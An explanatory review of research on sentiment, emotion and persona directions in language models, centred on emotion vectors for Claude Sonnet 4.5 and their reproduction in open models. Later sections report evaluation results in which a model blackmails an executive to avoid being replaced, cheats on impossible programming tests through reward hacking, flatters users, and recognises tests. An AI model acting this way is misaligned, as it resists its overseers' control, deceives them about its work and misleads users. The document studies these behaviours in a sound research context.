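Before Sofroniew and colleagues published their emotion vectors in April 2026, other researchers had looked for directions that represent sentiment, individual emotions and character traits. They tested sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, most thoroughly. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They then changed or removed the direction to test whether the models used it.

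### Five methods and one sentiment direction

The researchers wrote film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Changing the adjective and the verb reverses the sentiment without changing the rest of the text. They used five methods to compute a direction from the activations on the adjectives. The mean difference and logistic regression use labels, while the first principal component and k-means do not. K-means divides the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it switches the model's prediction.

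In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of a single direction. But the data made agreement easier, because the adjectives differed in little besides sentiment. The methods that didn't use labels therefore had no larger source of variation to pick up instead. All five methods also used the same adjectives, so any confound in those adjectives would affect all five directions.

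The researchers next tested the directions on words from web pages. GPT-4 labelled the words as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers checked whether those with the most extreme projections had the matching label. They also patched along each direction in Pythia 1.4B, replacing a review's projection with that of a review with the opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's prediction reversed. They did this for template reviews and for phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human labels.

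| Method | Web words classified correctly, GPT-2 small | Template reviews reversed, Pythia 1.4B | Real phrases reversed, Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Distributed alignment search | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | – | 0% | 0.6% |

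The choice of method mattered a great deal for the real phrases, even though the cosine similarities were high. The trained direction reversed about three times as many of these phrases as the mean difference did. Some of this lead probably comes from its training goal, for the reason Tanyel and Ayvaz give. On the template reviews, the trained direction moved the logit difference 109.8% of the way from one sentiment to the other, further than a real change of sentiment would.

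Training a plane instead of a line lowered the share of reversed phrases to 49.0%, and training three dimensions lowered it to 39.4%. The extra dimensions probably fitted details of the template, so this result does not show that sentiment has only one dimension. All the patching figures are somewhat inflated because they come from each method's best layer.

### Negation

In GPT-2 small, the sentiment direction reflects context as well as the tone of individual words, at least in short phrases such as "Don't doubt it". The reading for "doubt" in that sentence starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such examples and compared readings after the first and tenth layers. The sign reversed in 89% of cases when the direction was found using the mean difference, 100% with logistic regression and 78% with the first principal component.

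Tigges and colleagues traced part of how the model handles the word "hesitate" after a negation. In "I would not hesitate", an attention head in an early layer connects "hesitate" to the "not" before it. A neuron in the third feed-forward block is active on "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate" but not in the negated sentence. This difference helps activate a later neuron that responds to "hesitate" after a negation and has an output partly along the sentiment direction. Other neurons respond to "but" after "not bad", or to negative words after "didn't". The researchers call these examples anecdotal and did not work out the full mechanism.

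### Classification without the sentiment direction

Patching shows that changing the projection can change a prediction. To measure how much the model relies on the direction, Tigges and colleagues used directional ablation, which replaces each activation h with h − (h · v)v. With the earlier activation h = (3, 1) and unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), this subtracts (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has a projection of zero on v, and its projection on the perpendicular direction is still −1.8. (Zero is not always a neutral reading, since activations often share a large offset, so some experiments replace the projection with its average instead.)

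The test used Pythia 2.8B and real film reviews that contained at least one comma. The researchers kept only the reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the trained sentiment directions at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. The difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative" fell by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

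This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction to classify reviews. But about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy remained after the ablation, so the model also has other sources of information about sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suggest that they missed parts of the mechanism, or that other components compensated for the damage. The ablation also provides little evidence about tasks other than classification, such as writing a sympathetic reply.

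### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

When the researchers ablated the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points to 82%. Ablating it at all tokens lowered accuracy by 38 points, so they describe the commas as accounting for nearly half of the effect. The logit difference fell by 18% with ablation at commas and by 71% with ablation at all tokens, which puts the commas' share at about a quarter. Both measures show that the model uses information held at commas, even though commas have no sentiment of their own.

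Replacing each comma's entire activation with an average comma activation had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy by 19 points and the logit difference by 17%. So most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarisation motif. The model collects information about a clause at a later token, where subsequent tokens can read it. In the template reviews, for example, two attention heads in GPT-2 small copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second occurrence of "movie". Later heads read that sentiment from all three words when the model predicts how the review ends.

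A second experiment used short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. After both receive an invitation to a gala, Pythia 2.8B has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers reversed a preference by patching in information from a story with the opposite preferences. Patching the whole phrase cut the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma cut it by 38%, and patching only the comma cut it by 37%. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so the model could not shift attention away from the altered comma. The experiment shows how the model normally used the comma, but not how well the model could have done without it.

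The full stops mattered more when the relevant phrase was further away. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 1.15 after the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens. A strong emotion reading from the activations at a comma may therefore reflect the preceding clause, and a study that examined only emotional words would miss it.

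### Whether one direction is enough

Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the sentiment direction is (0, 1). Adding the sentiment direction gives (1, 1) for positive words, and subtracting it gives (1, −1) for negative ones. Both pairs of directions span the same plane, so the researchers cannot tell from their experiments whether the model has one two-ended sentiment direction or separate directions for positive and negative. They suspect that sentiment could also divide into more specific features.

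*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. It compares a model's activations on positive and negative texts about the same event, while varying how the texts use sentiment. If one direction were enough, the difference between the positive and negative activations would point the same way in every case, apart from noise. A difference that changes systematically with usage would mean that the shared direction misses part of how the model represents sentiment.

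### Six emotions in Llama 2

In 2023, Zou and colleagues studied separate emotions, rather than sentiment, in the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. One disgust scenario described finding a worm in an apple. The researchers plotted the model's activations with t-SNE, which draws a flat map that keeps similar points close together. Clusters for the six emotions formed gradually from layer to layer, and scenarios that mixed emotions, such as clearing out one's workspace for retirement, formed their own clusters.

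t-SNE can bend and stretch the space, so a cluster on such a map does not imply that an emotion has its own direction. Zou and colleagues therefore computed a reading vector for each emotion with their template method. They report that the vectors classified the scenarios effectively, but give no accuracy figure for text. In a related test on CLIP, a model that connects images with text, directions for the same six emotions identified a cartoon character's expressions with 61% to 74% accuracy at the best layer.

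Adding the emotion vectors to Llama 2 changed the tone of its answers, and some became as emotionally charged as reported conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Steering towards happiness also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Zou and colleagues interpret the changes in tone as evidence that the model tracks its own emotional responses. However, the changes may show only that the vectors can make the model write emotionally, since nobody had shown that these directions were active when the unsteered model answered as itself.

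### Twenty-six emotions from sparse autoencoder features

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, extended the list to 26 emotions in English and Chinese. They used existing sparse autoencoders for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each emotion, they started with words that people associate with its name and kept up to ten whose features most resembled those of the name. They then collected every feature that was active on any of these words.

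In Gemma, this produced 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, so the English "emotion space" contained roughly half of them. Many presumably respond to grammar, word form or other properties of short words rather than emotion, so the collection is better understood as a broad pool that includes emotion features.

Wu and colleagues compared the features with human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Valence is how pleasant something is, and arousal is how calm or agitated it is, so fear has low valence and high arousal. Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion space predicted these ratings about as well as all the autoencoder's features together, while features in neither space did significantly worse. Predictions were more accurate for valence than for arousal, and more accurate within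 a language than from one language to the other.

These predictions came from LightGBM, a non-linear method that combines many decision trees. They show that the activations contain information about valence and arousal, but not that the model represents either as a single direction. Wu and colleagues also drew a three-dimensional map in which words lay in order of valence and arousal. However, the method used the emotion labels to arrange the words, so the map is weaker evidence that the order comes from the model.

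The researchers then made steering vectors. To make the one for fear, they reduced 986 features to 45 with a method that finds recurring combinations of features, and built the vector from the decoder directions of those 45. The models wrote one sentence for each of 400 neutral words, such as "conduct", while the researchers increased the steering strength in steps. A separate classifier scored the sentences for six basic emotions. The score for the intended emotion rose with steering strength in both models, while scores for the other emotions generally fell.

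The selective rise is better evidence than a general change in tone would be, although a classifier may respond to a few emotional words. For the full set of 26 emotions, the researchers relied on examples, such as Gemma calling a moving painting an insult when they steered it towards anger. They acknowledge that subtle emotions were still hard to produce consistently, especially at high strengths.

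### Emotion circuits

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the parts of a model that compute an emotion, which a single vector does not reveal. It traces the expression of six basic emotions to neurons and attention heads, and groups those that work together into "emotion circuits". Changing a circuit's activity controlled the emotion in the model's text more accurately and expressively than the prompting and steering methods used for comparison.

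If this result holds more widely, a fixed vector misses part of how models produce emotional text. Steering vectors could still have the right direction, because a circuit can write to a concept direction through many components at once. The experiments used only English, and the researchers did not test whether a circuit stays the same after fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors

Character traits differ from emotions in that they should last across a conversation. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to find directions for traits automatically. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the researcher only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. The method then has four steps:

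1. Turn the description into contrasting system prompts, some asking for the trait and others asking for its absence or opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Record the activations on the answers and average them for each group.
4. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

The result is a mean difference, as in CAA, but it comes from complete answers instead of answer letters, which avoids the letter bias. The contrasting instructions could introduce another confound, because answers that follow an instruction to flatter the user may differ from other answers in length or style as well as sycophancy. In Braun and colleagues' tests, adding such instructions did not make CAA vectors more reliable.

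Subtracting a persona vector can suppress an unwanted trait, including one that appeared during fine-tuning. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a model without steering it, by projecting the model's activations onto the vector during a conversation. If the projection on a sycophancy vector rises from turn to turn, the model may be becoming more sycophantic, and researchers can check its answers.

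The same measurement can help predict the effects of training. Suppose the answers in a fine-tuning dataset have an average projection of 3 on the sycophancy vector, while the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1. Training on the dataset would then probably make the model more sycophantic, even if no single answer looks like flattery. The researcher could examine or remove the answers with the highest projections before training. The prediction depends on how accurately the vector represents sycophancy. For example, a vector that also encoded answer length would flag datasets with long answers.

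The textbook also describes a later study that used this method for the Big Five personality traits. It computed two vectors for each trait, one for each end of the scale, and added vectors together to control several traits at once. Addition works best if each vector affects only its own trait, but Blas and colleagues found that steering one of these traits considerably affected others.

### The Assistant Axis and refusal

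*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, applies the idea to a model's default character, the helpful assistant that developers create through post-training. The paper links this character to a direction that seems to combine properties of the assistant with those of the character types it draws on. People can deliberately prompt the model away from the assistant end of this direction, and it can also drift away during certain natural conversations.

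This complicates experiments on emotion. If a vector for anger also points away from the assistant end of the axis, steering with it might change behaviour mostly by moving the model out of its usual role. A researcher could test this by removing the part of the anger vector that lies along the axis and steering with the rest. Researchers have also linked refusal to a direction, so the same concern applies to experiments that measure whether a steered model declines a request.

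### Questions these studies left open

Most of this work measured how a model describes or expresses feelings. Tigges and colleagues studied judgements about reviews and characters, while Wu and colleagues studied the tone of sentences. A vector that makes a model write angrily does not necessarily affect which task it chooses or whether it cheats. Zou and colleagues' result on harmful requests and the side effects in PsySET suggested that emotion steering could change such decisions, but both came from adding vectors, so neither showed that an emotion direction affects decisions without steering.

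The experiments also did not separate specific emotions from general negativity. Fear, anger and sadness all have low valence, so their vectors could have similar effects because of that shared negativity. Testing this would require removing the component the vectors share and checking whether the fear and anger vectors still have different effects. High scores from an emotion classifier cannot show whether specific emotions influence behaviour such as cheating, which expresses no particular emotion.

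It was also unclear whether the directions represented the emotion of the user, the assistant or a character. Zou and colleagues' scenarios addressed the model as "you", which makes it hard to tell whether the model was recognising the emotion a situation would cause or representing the assistant as having it. Telling these apart requires conversations in which the user's emotion and the assistant's differ.

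## How emotion vectors are computed and tested

Sofroniew and colleagues published their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2 April 2026. They computed the vectors by combining steps that earlier researchers had used. They added tests of whose emotion the vectors reflect in a conversation, and steering experiments on decisions such as whether to cheat at a programming task.

### From stories to vectors

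The procedure has five steps:

1. List 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm", "desperate" and "vindictive".
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories have to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts.
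3. Run the model on the stories and average the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. Average the results for each emotion and subtract the mean across all the emotions.
5. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the principal components that together explain 50% of the variance in its activations, and remove them from each vector.

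This requires 1,200 stories for each emotion, or about 205,000 in total.

Zou and colleagues had also used a language model to write scenarios that evoke emotions without naming them, but for six emotions instead of 171. Subtracting a shared average is called mean-centring, which Jorgensen and colleagues had applied to generated stories in different genres. The method for computing persona vectors also averages activations over whole passages. The last step is the cleaning with neutral text described earlier, and the researchers' main findings hold without it.

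Most of the experiments use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the readings seemed to reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model was about to write.

CAA reads activations at a single answer letter and subtracts them within matched pairs of prompts. Emotion vectors don't use matched pairs, and because they don't use answer letters either, they cannot pick up a preference for "A" over "B". Topics still cancel out because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, but stock phrases that go with an emotion do not. For example, a character wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories that the paper prints, and in one of the "guilty" stories. The researchers checked 300 stories by hand for the intended emotion, and acknowledge that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

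The average they subtract is not neutral either. When they grouped the 171 vectors into ten clusters, 116 fell into those for fear, anger, despair, exhaustion or suspicion, so the average story is probably rather unhappy. A reading of zero means "like the average emotional story", not "without emotion". Subtracting the "calm" vector pushes activations from calm towards that average, which may partly explain why this made the model write as if panicking in later experiments.

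### Checking the vectors against text

The researchers first ran the model on a large collection of documents and conversations unrelated to the stories. The passages with the highest readings for each vector illustrated the corresponding emotion. They also used the logit lens to find which tokens each vector promoted most. The "desperate" vector promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", while the "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Because the prompt had banned the emotion words and their synonyms from the stories, the vectors cannot simply record how often those words appeared.

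Next, the researchers wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps. They measured how active each emotion vector was at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The vector for the intended emotion was generally highly active. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including one about a colleague who had taken credit for the user's work, which suggests that the measurements partly reflect the sympathetic reply the model is about to give.

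In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As they raised it from a safe amount to a life-threatening one, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

The dose test is important because vocabulary alone can reveal a lot about the emotion in a story. Barenholtz (2026, *World Properties without World Models*) replaced the model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories that another model wrote from the same prompt for 12 of the emotions. Directions computed by nearly the same recipe separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a random story with the emotion scores higher than a random story without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A vector that correctly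 sorts stories by emotion may therefore reflect little more than which words tend to occur together. The dose result is harder to explain this way, and Barenholtz does not apply his comparison to steering experiments.

The first steering tests used the prompt "How does he feel?" and a reply beginning "He feels". Adding a vector at strength 0.5 made the matching emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. When the question was "How do you feel?", related words became more likely too. For example, the "desperate" vector also promoted "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous". To check whether the vectors carried over events from the stories, the researchers asked "What just happened?" The steered model invented no such events and generally replied that it had no context for the question.

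### Valence and arousal

Vectors for similar emotions pointed in similar directions. Fear was close to anxiety and joy to excitement, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. Some negative values are inevitable because subtracting the overall mean makes the vectors sum to zero. Most of the ten clusters made sense, though one included "proud" with "spiteful" and "vindictive", and "nostalgic" was grouped with words for despair and shame.

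The researchers then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and roughly separated calm or reflective emotions from agitated ones. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with people's valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with their arousal ratings.

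Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, to have a similar structure. More than half of the variance lies outside these two components, so the vectors contain information beyond valence and arousal.

### Whose emotion the vectors reflect

Earlier studies could not show whether a direction represented the emotion of the user, the assistant or a character. To separate the first two, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. In one, a user cheerfully reports putting all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = 0.11) with readings at the colon before the reply. The readings at the colon predicted those during the reply much better (r = 0.87) than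 those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

However, the vectors record more than the speaker's emotion. When a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, the reading for "terrified" in later layers was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, even on the user's own words. The model seems to have represented the danger in the situation, which the user did not express.

Context had more influence in the later layers. In early layers, the "happy" reading on a word such as "happy" was about the same after "feeling" as after "not feeling". By the late layers, it had dropped to nearly zero after "not feeling". When a text described one person as calm and another as anxious, the reading on a later "her" gradually shifted across layers toward the emotion of the person it referred to.

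The researchers call the vectors "local" because they reflect the emotion that matters for the current or next phrase, no matter whose emotion it is. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" reading rises during the frightening parts and can fall afterwards.

Another experiment used dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, the researchers computed one vector for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. The two were nearly perpendicular, and the vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker. The results were similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and when the researchers relabeled the two as "Person 1" and "Person 2".

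The two kinds of vector also had different effects. When the message was "Hi, Claude.", adding the vector for a frightened speaker made the model write a plea for help, while adding the vector for the other speaker being frightened made it offer reassurance, beginning "Hello. You're safe." A study that uses only story vectors would miss part of how the model represents a user's emotions.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

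People who receive terrible news usually stay sad while they talk about something else. To find out whether the model represents a speaker's emotion in this lasting way, the researchers generated dialogues and stories with an introduction that described how a character felt. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell 15 emotions apart from the activations on that character's words. The probe's accuracy on examples held back from training was well above the 6.7% that guessing would give:

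| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe failed on ordinary documents, where its readings were very low and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training data. These may have come from the introductions, because most of the prompts used to generate them required the introduction to state the character's emotion outright. The model could have copied that information forward to the character's words, where a probe could read it without detecting any lasting state.

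The result does not rule out such a state, because the model could represent it non-linearly, or leave it at earlier tokens and use attention to retrieve it when needed. A language model can attend to the whole conversation every time it writes a token, so it has less need to keep the information active than a person, who carries a mood from one moment to the next.

The same project produced vectors from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent the denial of an emotion. Adding the vector for hidden fear to a story about a frightened man made him say "I'm not afraid of anything." Steering with the deflection vectors also had little or no effect on blackmail, which fits this interpretation. When the model replied calmly to users' insults, the vector for hidden anger was active and the ordinary "angry"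 vector was not, which could easily be mistaken for a hidden feeling.

### Preferences between activities

The first test of the model's decisions used 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers asked the model to choose between two activities labelled A and B, and compared the logits for the two letters. They tested all 4,032 ordered pairs, so every activity appeared equally often under each letter. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and the fraud scored 583.

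They then measured each emotion vector's activation on the words describing each activity. Elo scores tended to rise with the activation of the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and fall with that of the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

For the steering test, they split the activities into two equal groups and added a vector only on the words of activities in the first group. The strength was 0.5, at a range of middle layers. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An Elo difference of d corresponds to a choice rate of

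1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two activities started out equally preferred, steering with "blissful" on one of them would make the model choose it about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" instead would lower that to about 15%.

Across the 35 vectors tested, the correlation between a vector's readings and the unsteered model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than the two extreme cases because it links the vectors' readings in the unsteered model to their effects when added.

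Much of the pattern may come from valence, though, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively that emotion's vector tended to correlate with preference (a correlation of 0.76). If many of the vectors share a single direction for pleasantness, that direction could produce much the same result.

The steering strength is another reason for caution. At 0.3, the "blissful" vector made the model describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may damage the model's understanding of the text. In the preference test, the model may therefore have been choosing between an activity it understood and one it registered partly as general cheerfulness or hostility.

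### Blackmail

The blackmail test places the model in the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe and replace it in seven minutes, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

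The first blackmail experiment measured correlation without steering, using six versions of the scenario and 50 runs of each. The model blackmailed more often in versions with higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. Six versions are too few to establish much, but the readings differed even before the model began to write, so the differences were not just a result of the blackmail text.

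The researchers then steered the model with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the results at a strength of 0.05 for one version of the scenario and one of the programming tasks described below.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
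| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

(In an article for Anthropic's website, Sofroniew and colleagues give the 22% as the rate across several scenarios, whereas the paper gives it for one.)

The "desperate" and "calm" results are not fully independent. "Desperate" is among the tokens that the "calm" vector suppresses most, so the two vectors probably point in partly opposite directions.

This steering, at a strength of 0.05, was a tenth as strong as the 0.5 used in the preference experiment. Steering at 0.05 changes the cosine similarity between the activations and an emotion vector by roughly 0.05. In another part of the study, the average similarity between the activations just before a reply and the 171 vectors ranged from about −0.04 to 0.05, so at any one layer the change from steering was comparable to the largest of these averages.

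For comparison, the researchers steered with other emotion vectors and in the opposite direction, rather than with random vectors of the same length. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative valence alone does not explain the increase with "desperate". Other emotion vectors are in one respect a stricter control than random ones, because they also come from real text. But blackmail requires a plan with several steps, which almost any disturbance might disrupt. Without random vectors, it is hard to say how much of the reduction with "calm", "happy" or "sad" is specific to those emotions, so the increase with "desperate" is more informative.

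Steering toward anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate declined. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten anyone with. Strongly suppressing "calm" often had the same result. These runs did not count as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate does not always mean better behaviour. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then showed few of the moral doubts that it usually expressed even when it blackmailed someone.

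In the runs steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm", the model's written reasoning became frantic, with lines such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." Steering may therefore have raised the blackmail rate partly through this text, since blackmail is a more natural continuation once the model has written that it is about to die. Steering could also have raised the rate by making the model less likely to notice that it was in a test.

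### Cheating at impossible programming tasks

The programming test makes it easier to separate the decision from emotional language. In each of its seven tasks, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can admit this or resort to reward hacking, which means passing the tests without solving the task as intended.

In one task, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function. All the lists in the tests happen to rise in equal steps, so a formula gives their sum almost instantly. A typical cheating solution checked only ten numbers for equal steps and then applied the formula, so it would give the wrong answer for a list that broke the pattern later. In a run without steering, the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed, rose further when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the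 tests passed.

Across the seven tasks, increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The pattern was fairly consistent across tasks, although some tasks led to more cheating than others even without steering.

When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model's reasoning was visibly emotional. It included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. With the "desperate" vector at 0.05, the model cheated just as often on the summing task, but the printed example reads as composed and methodical. This is the study's strongest evidence that an emotion vector does more than make emotional words more likely. It does not show that desperation itself caused the cheating, because the vector might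 also contain a related concept, such as urgency or determination to finish, and "urgent" is one of the tokens it promotes most.

The researchers suggest monitoring such readings while a model is in use, because someone reading only the text could miss the warning. This would require evidence that high readings predict cheating in unsteered runs, which is separate from whether adding the vector causes cheating.

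### Sycophancy and harshness

The third behaviour is sycophancy. In the test scenarios, users make implausible claims, and the model should disagree without being unkind. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards calm therefore does not improve every behaviour. The "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" vectors also increased harshness, but their effect on sycophancy varied with the steering strength.

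For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model's reply politely explained coincidence and suggested a way to test the claim. Steering with "loving" at 0.1 produced the reply "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding." Steering with "calm" at −0.1 produced a reply that swore at the user and insisted that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

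The "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but increased flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues propose aiming for a balance, like that of a trusted adviser who disagrees warmly, or finding a way to separate warmth from agreement. They warn against simply training models not to express negative emotions, because this might teach a model to hide its representations of those emotions without removing them.

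### Before and after post-training

To find out where the representations come from, the researchers compared the finished model with its base model, the version before post-training. They used the same vectors for both, which assumes the directions mean the same thing in both models. The readings were largely similar, and steering affected the base model's preferences similarly. This suggests the model acquires most of these representations by learning to predict human writing, where representations of emotion help predict how an angry customer or a grieving character will act.

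Post-training increased the activation of the "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors just before the model's replies, and decreased that of the "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" vectors. When a user lavished praise on the base model, it wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The average shifts in activation were small, at most about 0.04 in cosine similarity, and were similar for neutral and distressing prompts. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the assistant's general tone more than its response to particular situations.

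### Limitations and the claim about functional emotions

The researchers computed the vectors from artificial stories, not from text in which the model was acting as the assistant. This may be one reason they found no emotion representations specific to the assistant, and they cannot rule out that such representations exist. They also stress that blackmail and cheating must have many causes besides emotion vectors. The steering results do not show how much of this behaviour the vectors normally cause. Measuring that would require ablating the vectors in unsteered runs.

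Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that abstract representations of emotion concepts help cause this. Under this definition, a model could have functional desperation without feeling anything, and the researchers do not address whether it has subjective experience. They also list differences from human emotions: the model has no body, the vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and there is no sign of a mood that persists from one token to the next.

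The word "emotions" may still suggest more than the experiments show. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". The cheating result holds whichever term is used, because researchers changed the activations in a known way and measured how behaviour changed afterwards.

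## Attempts to repeat the emotion-vector results in open models

Outside researchers cannot compute emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic has not released its weights. Anthropic published no code for the study either, as Hong notes in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026). Attempts to repeat the study therefore use open models and rebuild the method from its written description. A failed attempt does not show that the result for Claude was wrong, because the failure may come from the different model or from a difference in method.

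The attempts cover four parts of the original work: how the vectors are arranged, whether they detect emotions in text, whether steering with them changes preferences, and whether it affects misconduct such as blackmail. Work on the arrangement includes a workshop paper, and the best-controlled work on preferences is a preprint. The tests of misconduct are all small independent projects.

### Valence and arousal from layer to layer

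The workshop paper *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for the same 171 emotions in two open models: Apertus-8B, whose developers also released its training data, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion (the original study used 1,200), and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories. At every layer, they compared the first principal component of the vectors with human ratings of valence. The best correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

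The two models reached these values at very different depths. The table gives the correlations for the stories that Gemma wrote.

| Approximate depth in the network | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 66% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 81% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 96% | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The figures of 0.76 and 0.83 come from the best-scoring layer out of 31 and 40, respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues instead reported results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At the same relative depth, the result holds fairly well in Apertus but disappears in Gemma.

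Gemma's correlation falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17, but the model probably does not lose the information about valence in one step. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of the 171 vectors was between layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found at least 0.73 for every pair of layers in Gemma. The correlation could fall without such a loss. For example, if the variance of valence is 10 at both layers and the variance of another property rises from 9 to 11, the first component switches to that property. Training a probe to predict the valence ratings at each layer could test this.

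Something similar may explain the low correlations in the early layers of Apertus. From layer 2 to layer 8, the correlation stays at 0.015 on one set of stories and 0.089 on the other. Values this constant suggest that a property unrelated to emotion dominates the first component in these layers.

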